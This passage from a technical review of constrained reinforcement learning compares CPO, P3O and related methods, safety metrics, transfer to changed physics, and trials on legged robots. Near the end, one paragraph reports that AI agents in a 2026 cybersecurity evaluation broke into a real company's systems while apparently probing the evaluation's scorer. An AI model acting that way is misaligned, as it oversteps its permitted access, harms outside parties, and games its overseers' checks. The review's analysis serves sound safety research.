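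They instead limit the expected future cost from every state that the agent visits:

Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ

where Q_C is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They use δ = 0.1 in every task. With γ = 0.99, a contact that is certain to happen in 100 steps already exceeds this limit, so the agent has to start avoiding it now. A constant risk p at each step gives a Q_C of 100p, so the limit allows a p of 0.001, or about one contact in 1,000 steps. Both policies in the table break it. The first has a Q_C of about 2.5 if its contacts are evenly spread, and the second reaches about 92 as it enters the hazard.

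This constraint detects danger confined to a few states, which an average over whole episodes can dilute. It requires a network that predicts future cost accurately in every state, including dangerous ones the agent rarely visits.

The 2023 evaluation tested five methods on six tasks with five seeds. One was the safety layer, which also appears in GUARD. Another was Recovery RL, which hands control to a second policy when the predicted risk is too high. Two were Lagrangian methods, one with a single multiplier and the other, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), with a network that gives each state its own multiplier. The paper's own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), trains a policy with P3O's exact penalty, then makes up to 20 small corrections to each proposed action to lower the predicted cost. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a cost after training.

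| Task | USL | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 0.63 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 1.07 | 95.34 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.00 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 12.89 |
| Drone following a path | 0.17 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 48.40 |
| Safety Gym navigation | 1.49 | 5.17 | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 5.41 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 0.17 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 12.56 |
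| Driving in traffic | 0.85 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 3.81 |

USL had the lowest figure in five tasks, but it reached zero only in pole balancing. In Safety Gym navigation, its figure was 1.49%, which is below the 2.5% that a limit of 25 allows but still far from accident-free. Its return there was 6.36, compared with 13.65 for the unconstrained agent.

The evaluation didn't include CPO or P3O, so it can't change their ranking, but it did test P3O's exact penalty. On the speed-limit task, unsafe steps fell from 95% to 5% with the penalty alone, to 39% with the correction alone, and to 0.63% with both. These results may not carry over to P3O itself, which limits only the average cost.

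When cost measures severity, a designer may care most about the worst step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the expected value of the highest step cost in an episode. The algorithm tracks the highest cost so far, starting from zero, and records only the increase when a step exceeds it. Step costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 give increases of 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the maximum, 0.9. Because the maximum is expressed as a sum, the theory behind CPO can be adapted to it.

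By this measure the second policy in the first table looks safer. Its highest step cost is 1 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.1, while the first policy's is always 1. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that limiting an expected maximum still leaves room for rare, large violations. Its method limits the mean plus k times the variance. For the second policy this is 0.1 + 0.09k, which exceeds the first policy's score of 1 when k is above 10. In the 2023 tests, which included CPO with a target cost of zero but not P3O, algorithms without per-step constraints were more likely to explore unsafe states for extra reward.

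### The longest unsafe run

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure of how long an agent stays in danger during training, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). The published scores are calculated in four steps.

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Keep the highest result in each batch of episodes, where a batch is what the agent collects before an update.
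3. Divide the training run into thirds, and in each third select the tenth of the batches with the highest results.
4. Average the selected results.

With batches of ten episodes, the first policy in the opening table scores 0.001 and the second scores 0.25. The calculation needs only the order of the costs and the length of each episode, so any benchmark could easily add it. It ignores how severe each unsafe step is. Dividing by length also means that 5 unsafe steps in a 10-step episode score 0.5, twice as much as 250 in 1,000. The paper's reason for dividing by length is that a robot that falls early can otherwise appear safe just because its episodes are short.

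The tests compared CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with three off-policy algorithms, which also learn from stored older data. Each algorithm ran with three seeds. On PointGoal1, CPO had the lowest cost rate of the five, 0.01. But its EMCC was 0.19 or 0.20 in every third of training, which means nearly 200 unsafe steps in a row in a 1,000-step episode. SAC-Lagrangian, one of the off-policy algorithms, had a higher cost rate, 0.06, but a lower EMCC, 0.07 to 0.11.

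CPO's final policies on this task resembled the second policy in the opening table. Their average cost was 42.6, and the average over the worst half of the episodes was 85.2, exactly twice as much, so the better half had no cost. The sample was only ten episodes per seed. CPO's average return was slightly negative, so its low cost rate during training didn't come from reaching goals while avoiding hazards.

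CPO drops from first to third on PointGoal1 when ranked by EMCC, but the comparison is biased against it because its batches held ten episodes and the off-policy algorithms' batches held one. Suppose one episode in 100 contains a 250-step run. The worst tenth of ten-episode batches would average about 0.24, but the worst tenth of one-episode batches would average only 0.025. The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian is fairer because both used the same batch size. CPO had the lower EMCC in each third of training on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and also the lower cost rate, so ranking by EMCC doesn't change their order.

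On Circle2D, a small task introduced in the same paper, the order did change, but misleadingly. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden disc, and should approach through a corridor cut into the far side. On three of the four levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the disc. Its cost rate was about twice CPO's, yet its EMCC was lower in every third of training, because the direct route took only about nine unsafe steps out of 50. CPO explored the edge of the disc and sometimes stayed inside longer. The paper recommends reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which here stayed above the limit. None of these tests included P3O.

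### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may exceed the cost limit:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

where C is the total cost of one episode. With ε = 0.02, the second policy in the opening table fails, because 10% of its episodes cost more than 25. With ε = 0.1 it passes, and it would still pass if its bad episodes cost 1,000 instead of 250. A limit on the average of the worst tenth, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), would catch that difference.

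The simplest way to enforce a chance constraint is to give an episode a cost of 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and then run CPO on this new cost. But if 2% of episodes exceed the limit, a batch of 100 contains only about two that carry any information. Canary, the algorithm in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead works from the mean μ and the variance σ² of the episode costs. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with μ below d,

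P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

d − μ ≥ σ·√(1/ε − 1).

For ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the average can be at most 30. If costs followed a bell curve, about two standard deviations would be enough, but the inequality has to hold for every distribution.

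To control the variance, Canary needs a cost per step that adds up to C². It shows the agent the running total y and, without discounting, assigns a cost of c² + 2yc at each step. The first contact then adds 1, the 25th adds 49, and all 25 together add 625, which is 25². Canary uses this cost in a CPO-style update, together with the usual limit on the average. If no nearby policy satisfies both constraints, it reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint while keeping the average within the limit. If it can't bring even the average within the limit, it lowers the average first.

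The tests used ε = 0.02 and 30 seeds on three tasks: an ant with a limited battery, a version of PointGoal, and a walk across a small grid with icy squares. CPO constrained the number of violating episodes, and CVaR-CPO constrained the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Algorithm | Ant: episodes over limit | Ant: return | PointGoal: episodes over limit | PointGoal: return | Ice: episodes over limit | Ice: return |
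|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

Canary met the 2% target in 82 of its 90 runs, while CPO met it in only 2. But this safety came with a much lower return. On PointGoal, Canary earned about 6% of PPO's return, and CVaR-CPO met the target in as many runs as Canary with a higher average return.

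Canary also succeeded in large part because Cantelli's inequality is conservative. In every ant and PointGoal run, the final policies violated the Cantelli constraint, yet most still kept bad episodes below 2%. The conservatism was needed because a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have predicted roughly one bad episode in a billion for the ant, when the actual rate was about two in a thousand.

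In these results, CPO is worse than Canary at enforcing a chance constraint. The results don't show how often ordinary CPO, which limits average cost, produces bad episodes, and P3O wasn't tested. Canary's advantage depends on most episodes having some cost, because its estimates use every episode with a cost above zero, while CPO's use only those over the limit. If the only cost comes from a rare crash, these are the same episodes and the advantage disappears.

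### The case for the average

In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues list chance constraints, CVaR limits and separate limits for each state as extensions of the same framework, but the benchmark scores average cost. The cost rate counts all cost because, they argue, equal sums of cost typically represent equal amounts of risk. The designer can lower the limit or change the cost function, and in their view a suitable cost function can express a vast range of constraints.

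The average is also comparatively easy to estimate. The analysis behind Canary finds that every episode with a cost contributes to estimates of both the average and Canary's own constraint, while a count of violations uses only the episodes with violations.

A cost that increases with severity can distinguish the two policies in the opening table. Suppose the first step of an unsafe run costs 1, the second 2, and so on. The first policy still averages 25. A run of 250 steps now costs 31,375, so the second policy averages about 3,138, far over the limit. The agent must be able to observe how long it has been in the hazard, or it can't predict the cost of the next step.

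Lowering the limit also restricts bad episodes. Since cost is never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that

P(C ≥ L) ≤ J_C / L

where J_C is undiscounted and L is any level of cost. An average of 25 allows at most 10% of episodes to cost 250 or more, which is exactly what the second policy does. An average of 2.5 allows at most 1%. No assumption about the distribution is necessary.

The defence works best when harms are frequent and interchangeable, such as wear on a joint or brief contact with a soft obstacle. It weakens as the acceptable risk gets smaller. For the average to guarantee that at most one episode in 10,000 has a cost of 250 or more, it would have to be 0.025 or lower, which is one unsafe step in 40 episodes. Neither CPO nor the Lagrangian methods reliably reached GUARD's target of zero, and an average as low as 0.025 is hard to verify.

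### Rare and severe failures

Suppose a policy crashes in one episode out of 10,000 and incurs no other cost. The designer would have to give a crash a cost of 250,000 for the average to reach the limit of 25. The average over all episodes would then reflect the danger correctly, but the measured average usually would not. The 2019 runs with Point and Car used 30 episodes per update, and 99.7% of such batches would contain no crash. Their measured cost would be 0, so neither CPO's constraint nor P3O's penalty would correct the policy. In the remaining batches, the measured cost would jump to at least 8,333, and the algorithm would have to correct the policy using data that usually included only one crash.

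Ten million training steps are 10,000 episodes of this length. If the risk stayed constant, 37% of training runs would have no crashes and therefore a perfect cost rate.

The other measures have the same weakness, because a crash that hasn't happened adds nothing to EMCC, the variance of the cost, or the data for predicting future cost. A designer can instead assign a cost to events that tend to precede a crash, such as near misses or high speed close to people. These events are common enough to learn from, but the cost function will be wrong if they don't lead to the crashes in question.

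How many episodes without a failure would show that failures are rare? If the probability of failure is p, the chance of n independent episodes without one is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a p of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p = 0.0001:

0.9999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability, at 95% confidence |
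|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Ruling out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p episodes without a failure. The EMCC tests scored final policies on 10 episodes per seed in Safety-Gymnasium and 100 in Circle2D, so even if a policy never failed, they couldn't rule out a failure rate of 25% in Safety-Gymnasium or 2% in Circle2D.

If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 47,400 episodes. The policy must also stay fixed, because any further training produces a new policy with an unknown failure rate. The result applies only to that policy, so it is weak evidence about the policies CPO or P3O would produce with other seeds.

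With 1,000-step episodes, the test takes about 30 million steps. At the speed CRAX reached with its humanoid, a simulator could finish the test in about a minute and a half. A real robot making 20 decisions a second would need 17 days of continuous operation without a failure, and the bound would hold only for the conditions in which the robot ran.

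## Real-world failures that the benchmarks do not test

A policy's expected cost depends on its surroundings as well as on the policy itself. To make this explicit, write J_C(π, M), where M stands for the physics, the sensors and everything else around the agent. A benchmark measures J_C(π, M₀) in a simulator M₀, usually the one in which the agent trained. A low cost there puts no limit on the cost in a different environment. A designer who expects M to vary within some set U would need

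max over M in U of J_C(π, M) ≤ d,

so that the policy stays within the limit even under the worst of the expected conditions. CPO and P3O constrain the cost only in the environment that supplies their training data.

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) surveys how real conditions can differ from M₀. A faulty sensor may give the agent a wrong picture of its state. The motors may not carry out the action the policy chose. The environment may respond to an action differently than the simulator did. Safety Gym draws a new layout for every episode, but the robot's mass, motors and sensors stay the same.

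### Changed physics

Suppose a robot slows down only through drag, a force b·v proportional to its speed v. With mass m, it coasts a distance of

m·v / b

before it stops. If the real robot is 1.5 times as heavy as the simulated one and the drag is half as strong, it coasts three times as far. A policy that learned to release the throttle 1 unit before a hazard, because the robot coasted 0.8 units in the simulator, would now stop 1.4 units past the hazard's edge.

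A robot can also learn different behaviour in different simulators. Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020), in *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, trained a model of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to run forwards in three simulators with the same PPO settings and reward. In RaiSim the robot learned something like a gallop. In PyBullet it pushed itself along with only its hind legs. In MuJoCo it struggled, mainly because its joints did not reliably reach the policy's target positions. Changing the model of the motors also changed what the robot learned, and none of the resulting policies was inherently stable. The researchers eventually trained a neural network to imitate the motors.

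*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a suite that deliberately changes the physics. Its tasks are to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a simplified drone, either holding it steady or making it follow a path. Researchers can randomise the starting position, the masses and the length of the pole. They can also add noise or sudden jolts to the controls and sensor readings, or push the robot with an outside force such as wind.

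One test varied the pole's length and, separately, added noise to the controls. PPO coped better with unfamiliar lengths after training on poles of random length. RAP, an agent trained against simulated opponents that disturbed its controls, handled noisy controls well but was less robust to a wrong pole length, so training for one disturbance gave limited protection against another. Controllers that used an approximate model of the physics seemed to suffer less from a wrong pole length than the reinforcement learning agents did. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise to similar systems.

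None of the reinforcement learning agents in that test had a cost limit, and the suite includes neither CPO nor P3O. A separate test examined constraints by having a drone follow a path that ran outside its permitted area. A controller with a learned correction to its physics model stayed within the limits but followed the path less accurately. PPO with a safety layer, which replaces actions it predicts to be unsafe, struggled to balance following the path with staying within the limits.

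### Moving a constrained agent to a new environment

Developers usually train an agent for a dangerous task in an environment where violations do no harm, then move it to one where they do. *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) studies this approach with an agent that uses vision to avoid obstacles. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) examines transfer when the physics differs between the two environments.

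In one experiment with the Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium, researchers first trained a policy, called the guide, only to move around without exceeding a cost limit. They then varied the robot's mass and friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original values, using eight values of each for a total of 64 combinations. To prepare some guides for the change, they mixed random noise into every action during training. At a noise weight of 0.29, for example, the robot carried out 71% of the guide's action plus 29% noise.

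The table shows each guide's cost over the 64 combinations, for three of the six noise weights and for a guide trained without noise.

| Noise weight | One hazard: worst | One hazard: average | Five hazards: worst | Five hazards: average | Eight hazards, eight vases: worst | Eight hazards, eight vases: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 316.7 | 862.6 | 268.6 | 536.9 | 89.3 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 438.1 | 842.8 | 179.2 | 89.7 | 34.2 |
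| 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 91.3 | 21.5 | 286.2 | 126.5 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 18.1 | 859.0 | 168.2 |

Most guides had learned a safe policy under the original physics, so the large costs come mainly from the change in physics. Adding noise in training sometimes helped a lot, as in the one-hazard task, and sometimes made matters worse. Zubia and colleagues warn that the table can't show which noise weight is best, because they trained only one batch of guides. The cost limits during training were 5, 8 and 25 for the three tasks. If those limits apply to the totals in the table, no guide in the paper kept its average cost within the limit in the two harder tasks.

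The guide is meant to protect a new agent, the student, while it learns to reach a goal. The student acts until something incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. In the task with five hazards, with 1.5 times the original mass and half the original friction, the student had almost no excess cost from the start of training when its guide had trained with a noise weight of 0.29. But a guide that is safe by itself can still protect its student poorly. In the task with one hazard, the guide with the same noise weight incurred very little cost by itself but protected its student exceptionally badly in the worst conditions.

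The paper also proves that a guide will be safe in the new environment if it is safe under all physics within some distance δ of the original. For the proof to apply, δ must be large enough to cover every way the new environment can behave, so the designer must already have a policy that is safe under all those conditions. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no such policy. Their new environments were still simulations, and their students learned with two off-policy algorithms, SAC and DDPG, so the results don't show how CPO or P3O would perform.

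### Conditions that change during training

A robot that works for months will wear out, break and move from one job to another. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether constrained agents can keep learning through such changes. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at an earlier task when it learns a new one.

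Two of their benchmarks use robots with a speed limit, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. After every million steps, the robot either loses legs or gets them back. The half-cheetah loses its front or back leg, and the ant loses both front or both back legs. The third benchmark uses a robot arm that must turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the angle at which the mug is tilted, up to 90 degrees when it lies flat.

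Each algorithm ran with five seeds. Forgetting is the performance the robot has lost when it returns to a task, divided by the performance it gained by learning that task. Total cost is the cost during training, averaged over the visits to each task.

| Algorithm | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah forgetting | Half-cheetah cost | Arm success rate | Arm forgetting | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
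| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

With the half-cheetah, CPO incurred about 7% of PPO's cost and less than either Lagrangian method. But it forgot more than any other algorithm, losing over half of what it had gained on a task by the time it returned to it. It also forgot the most with the ant, with a forgetting score of 0.303, while no other algorithm scored above 0.051. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO learned the ant task faster than the others and so had more to lose.

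The arm was harder for the constrained methods, and only CPO learned the tasks. Its cost was still 61% of PPO's, and the results varied so much between runs and tasks that this reduction is uncertain. The Lagrangian methods' low forgetting means little here because they had hardly learned anything.

CPO's cost jumped when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, and again when that change was repeated, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. This may happen because CPO learns movements that keep the cost low on the way to one target, and nothing in its update preserves them once the target moves. After the change, it must collect high-cost experience before it can correct the policy. The agents in the experiment had information about when the task changed, which a real robot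 may lack.

Safe EWC, one of the paper's own proposals, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and resists changes to the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks. It had the lowest cost with both running robots. The fixed penalty may explain much of this, but the paper doesn't test the penalty without the protection against forgetting. With the arm, Safe EWC succeeded only 14% of the time, so choosing a penalty weight is still difficult.

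The speed-limit tasks also make damage look less dangerous than it can be. A robot that has lost a leg runs more slowly, so it stays under the speed limit. Losing a leg on a staircase would be more dangerous. This study did not test P3O.

### Wrong sensor readings

Safety Gym's simulated lidar never misses an object within range, but a real sensor can miss one or measure its distance incorrectly. The policy then chooses an action based on the faulty reading, even though the action's outcome depends on the robot's actual state.

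Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested constrained policies against deliberately falsified observations. They found that the optimal solutions to many constrained problems are not safe under such an attack. Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning did not always work, so the researchers proposed two new ones, one that chooses false observations to maximise the cost and one that chooses them to maximise the reward.

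The two-route example shows why it can work. The best feasible policy takes the short route half the time, with a return of 8 and a cost of 25, exactly at the limit. If false readings lead the agent to take the short route 80% of the time, its return rises to 9.2 and its cost to 34. No feasible policy has a return above 8, so any disturbance that raises the return above 8 must also break the limit. An operator who watched only the reward would think the agent had improved.

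This argument applies to any algorithm that finds the best feasible policy, including CPO and P3O when they succeed. A policy well below the limit has more room for error but usually earns less reward. Ordinary sensor noise is often less harmful than an attack because it isn't chosen to do damage, but when a policy is exactly at the limit, any disturbance that raises its average cost makes it infeasible. Liu, Guo and colleagues also propose a way to train agents against false observations.

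Accurate observations can be hard to use as well, as the CRAX experiments with camera images showed.

### Missing or wrong costs

A benchmark gives the agent the correct cost under its own rules at every step, because the simulator tracks the position of every object. In PointGoal1, those rules assign no cost to hitting the vase, so a policy could hit it throughout an episode and still have a perfect safety score. Outside a simulator, the designer must decide which events count as harm and find a way to detect them.

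Missed detections loosen the cost limit. If a robot's contact sensor misses 40% of collisions at random, a measured cost of 25 corresponds to a true cost of 25/0.6, or about 42. Misses that follow a pattern are worse. If the sensor never registers soft objects and the quickest path runs through them, training will push the robot towards that path, because it earns more reward at no measured cost.

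Ray and colleagues expect that designers can learn costs from people's judgements, for example by asking them to rank examples of behaviour, and reuse the resulting rules in other tasks. They also conjecture that listing the "don'ts" separately makes safety rules easier to learn, because a learning algorithm needs less data when its design matches the structure of the problem.

There is some evidence for the conjecture about transfer. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a network called a safety critic on one set of tasks, then used it to restrict an agent's behaviour while it learned new ones. They tested this in simulated navigation, four-legged walking and turning an object in a robotic hand. In all three, the agent learned faster and had substantially fewer accidents than with earlier methods. The experiment shows that knowledge of how to avoid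 a known kind of accident can transfer between related tasks. However, accidents such as falling over or dropping an object are easy to define, and the experiment did not test whether an agent can learn what people would regard as harm.

Another approach is to infer the constraints from experts' behaviour. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constraints in practical applications are often unknown and difficult to specify. Demonstrations can be ambiguous, though. A driver who never enters the left-hand lane may be obeying a rule or may have had no reason to overtake. Experts also avoid accidents, so their demonstrations contain few examples of failure.

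*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked people to compare a language model's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learned a cost from the harmlessness comparisons. A Lagrangian method, rather than CPO or P3O, then trained the language model to be helpful while keeping the learned cost under a limit. This supports the claim that people's judgements can supply a usable cost function, but it doesn't test whether that function would transfer to a robot or a very different task.

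A learned cost also weakens any guarantee the constraint provides, since the limit applies to the network's estimate and not to the true cost. If the estimate is too low by an average of 0.02 per step in the states the agent visits, the true cost over 1,000 steps is 20 higher than estimated, which is almost as much as the usual limit of 25. The designer can measure the error on old data, but training changes which states the agent visits. It moves the agent toward states with high reward and low estimated cost, including some where the estimate is wrong.

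A cost function that covers only events inside a test environment would not count damage outside it, such as damage to another company's computers. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that in July 2026, AI agents it was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident illustrates the gap in such cost functions but is not evidence about CPO or P3O.

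### Trials on physical robots

The most relevant physical trial, from ETH Zürich, used a modified P3O. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) first compared five algorithms in simulation: P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, IPO, CRPO and FOCOPS. It left out CPO because its second-order calculations need too much computing. A simulated ANYmal had to walk on flat ground at a requested velocity without turning any joint faster than 6 radians per second, and the target was zero violations.

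The researchers also changed P3O and called the new version N-P3O. It normalises the cost advantages and rescales the offset in the cost term to match, which avoids the mismatch in the published formula. The table gives the average reward and the number of violations per episode.

| Algorithm | Penalty factor κ | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | none | 24.96 | 533.44 |
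| P3O | 1 | 25.23 | 61.84 |
| P3O | 10 | 25.19 | 5.16 |
| P3O | 30 | 24.88 | 2.95 |
| P3O | 60 | 24.71 | 1.28 |
| P3O | 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |

P3O removed nearly all of PPO's violations and lost only about 3% of the reward. It needed a κ well above the original paper's setting of 20 to get close to zero violations, which supports the complaint that penalty methods need large, carefully chosen factors. N-P3O did as well on the first attempt with κ = 1. PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO also got below one violation per episode after tuning, at 0.99 and 0.96 respectively. These differences are small compared with the variation in the results, so N-P3O's main advantage was that it needed less tuning.

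Lee and colleagues trained an N-P3O policy in simulation for a real robot with wheels on its four legs. They compared it with a PPO policy whose reward penalised violations of the physical limits that N-P3O treated as constraints. They recorded the robot's joint speeds as it drove over a block 20 centimetres high at a requested speed of 1 metre per second, and as it walked sideways at its maximum speed. They report that physical constraints helped the policies transfer to the real robot and reduced operational errors.

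This is evidence that a version of P3O can produce a usable controller outside a simulator, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, which only a very large number of trials could rule out. The constraints protect the machine more than anyone near it, since they limit joint speeds, motor torques, abrupt commands and contact between the robot's body and its surroundings. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), which appears to be the published version of the study, covers three robot models and reaches the same general conclusion.

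The closest physical test of CPO is the ANYmal work by Gangapurwala and colleagues. They first tried an objective like CPO's in simulation, but saw no improvement after 5 billion steps and could not get the robot walking. They then trained a policy to imitate an existing controller, continued with a PPO objective and a fixed penalty on the cost, and imposed CPO's cost condition only at the end. The policy that transferred to the real ANYmal therefore used CPO's constraint but not its algorithm. The researchers also tested it after changing the robot's physical properties and while varying the time between control steps.

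Other teams have used different constrained methods on legged robots. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) demonstrated its controllers in real-world settings, using what Lee and colleagues describe as a modified version of IPO. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations", 2024) turns a constraint violation into a probability that the episode ends and the agent loses its future reward. In simulation, it earned more reward than N-P3O and adhered better to the torque limits. The researchers then tested CaT on a real obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform as high as the robot's base, and measured its success rate and the share of time that any joint exceeded its torque limit.

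None of these trials used CPO or P3O in its published form. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, notes that P3O has reduced constraint violations in four-legged robots and describes CPO as hard to scale to several constraints. It also cautions that methods that work on four-legged robots may not work on humanoids, which are less forgiving of errors.

### Free resets and harmless collisions

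All these locomotion policies were trained in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Lee and colleagues describe training directly on the hardware as impractical and hazardous. It would also be slow. At 100 decisions a second, a real robot would need about 19 months to complete the 5 billion steps that Gangapurwala and colleagues ran without success.

CPO was originally meant to keep an agent safe while it learns, but simulators test this ability very leniently. If an agent trained for 10 million steps and spent exactly the permitted 25 steps of each 1,000-step episode in unsafe contact, the benchmark would record no violation, even though the agent would have spent 250,000 steps in unsafe contact. At 20 steps a second, that is about three and a half hours of collisions in less than six days of training.

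In a simulator, the unsafe steps that CPO and P3O learn from use only computing time. When an episode ends, the program puts the robot upright at a new starting point, and nobody has to repair it or replace what it hit. On a real robot, one hard collision could end the training, or bend a joint and change the physics for every later step.

An experiment in the *CaT* paper shows how much learning can depend on being able to continue after a violation. One of the baselines ended an episode as soon as the robot violated any constraint, and it failed completely to learn to walk. According to the paper, an untrained robot always violates some constraint at the beginning, so it never gets far enough to learn from reward. The baseline could still start a new episode after every failure, which a physical robot might not be able to do.

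The number of accidents before the policy becomes safe is the main concern for agents that train in the real world. It matters little if only the final policy will run on a real machine. Ray and colleagues proposed their benchmark because they expected more agents to train directly in the real world, especially where they deal with people, whose behaviour is hard to simulate.

One way to train on a real robot is to have a separate controller take over when the learner gets into danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) uses this method and counts falls during training. In simulation, the recovery controller was a neural network. On the physical robot, a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the physics worked better. The paper suggests that the conventional controller transferred more easily because it had fewer settings to tune.
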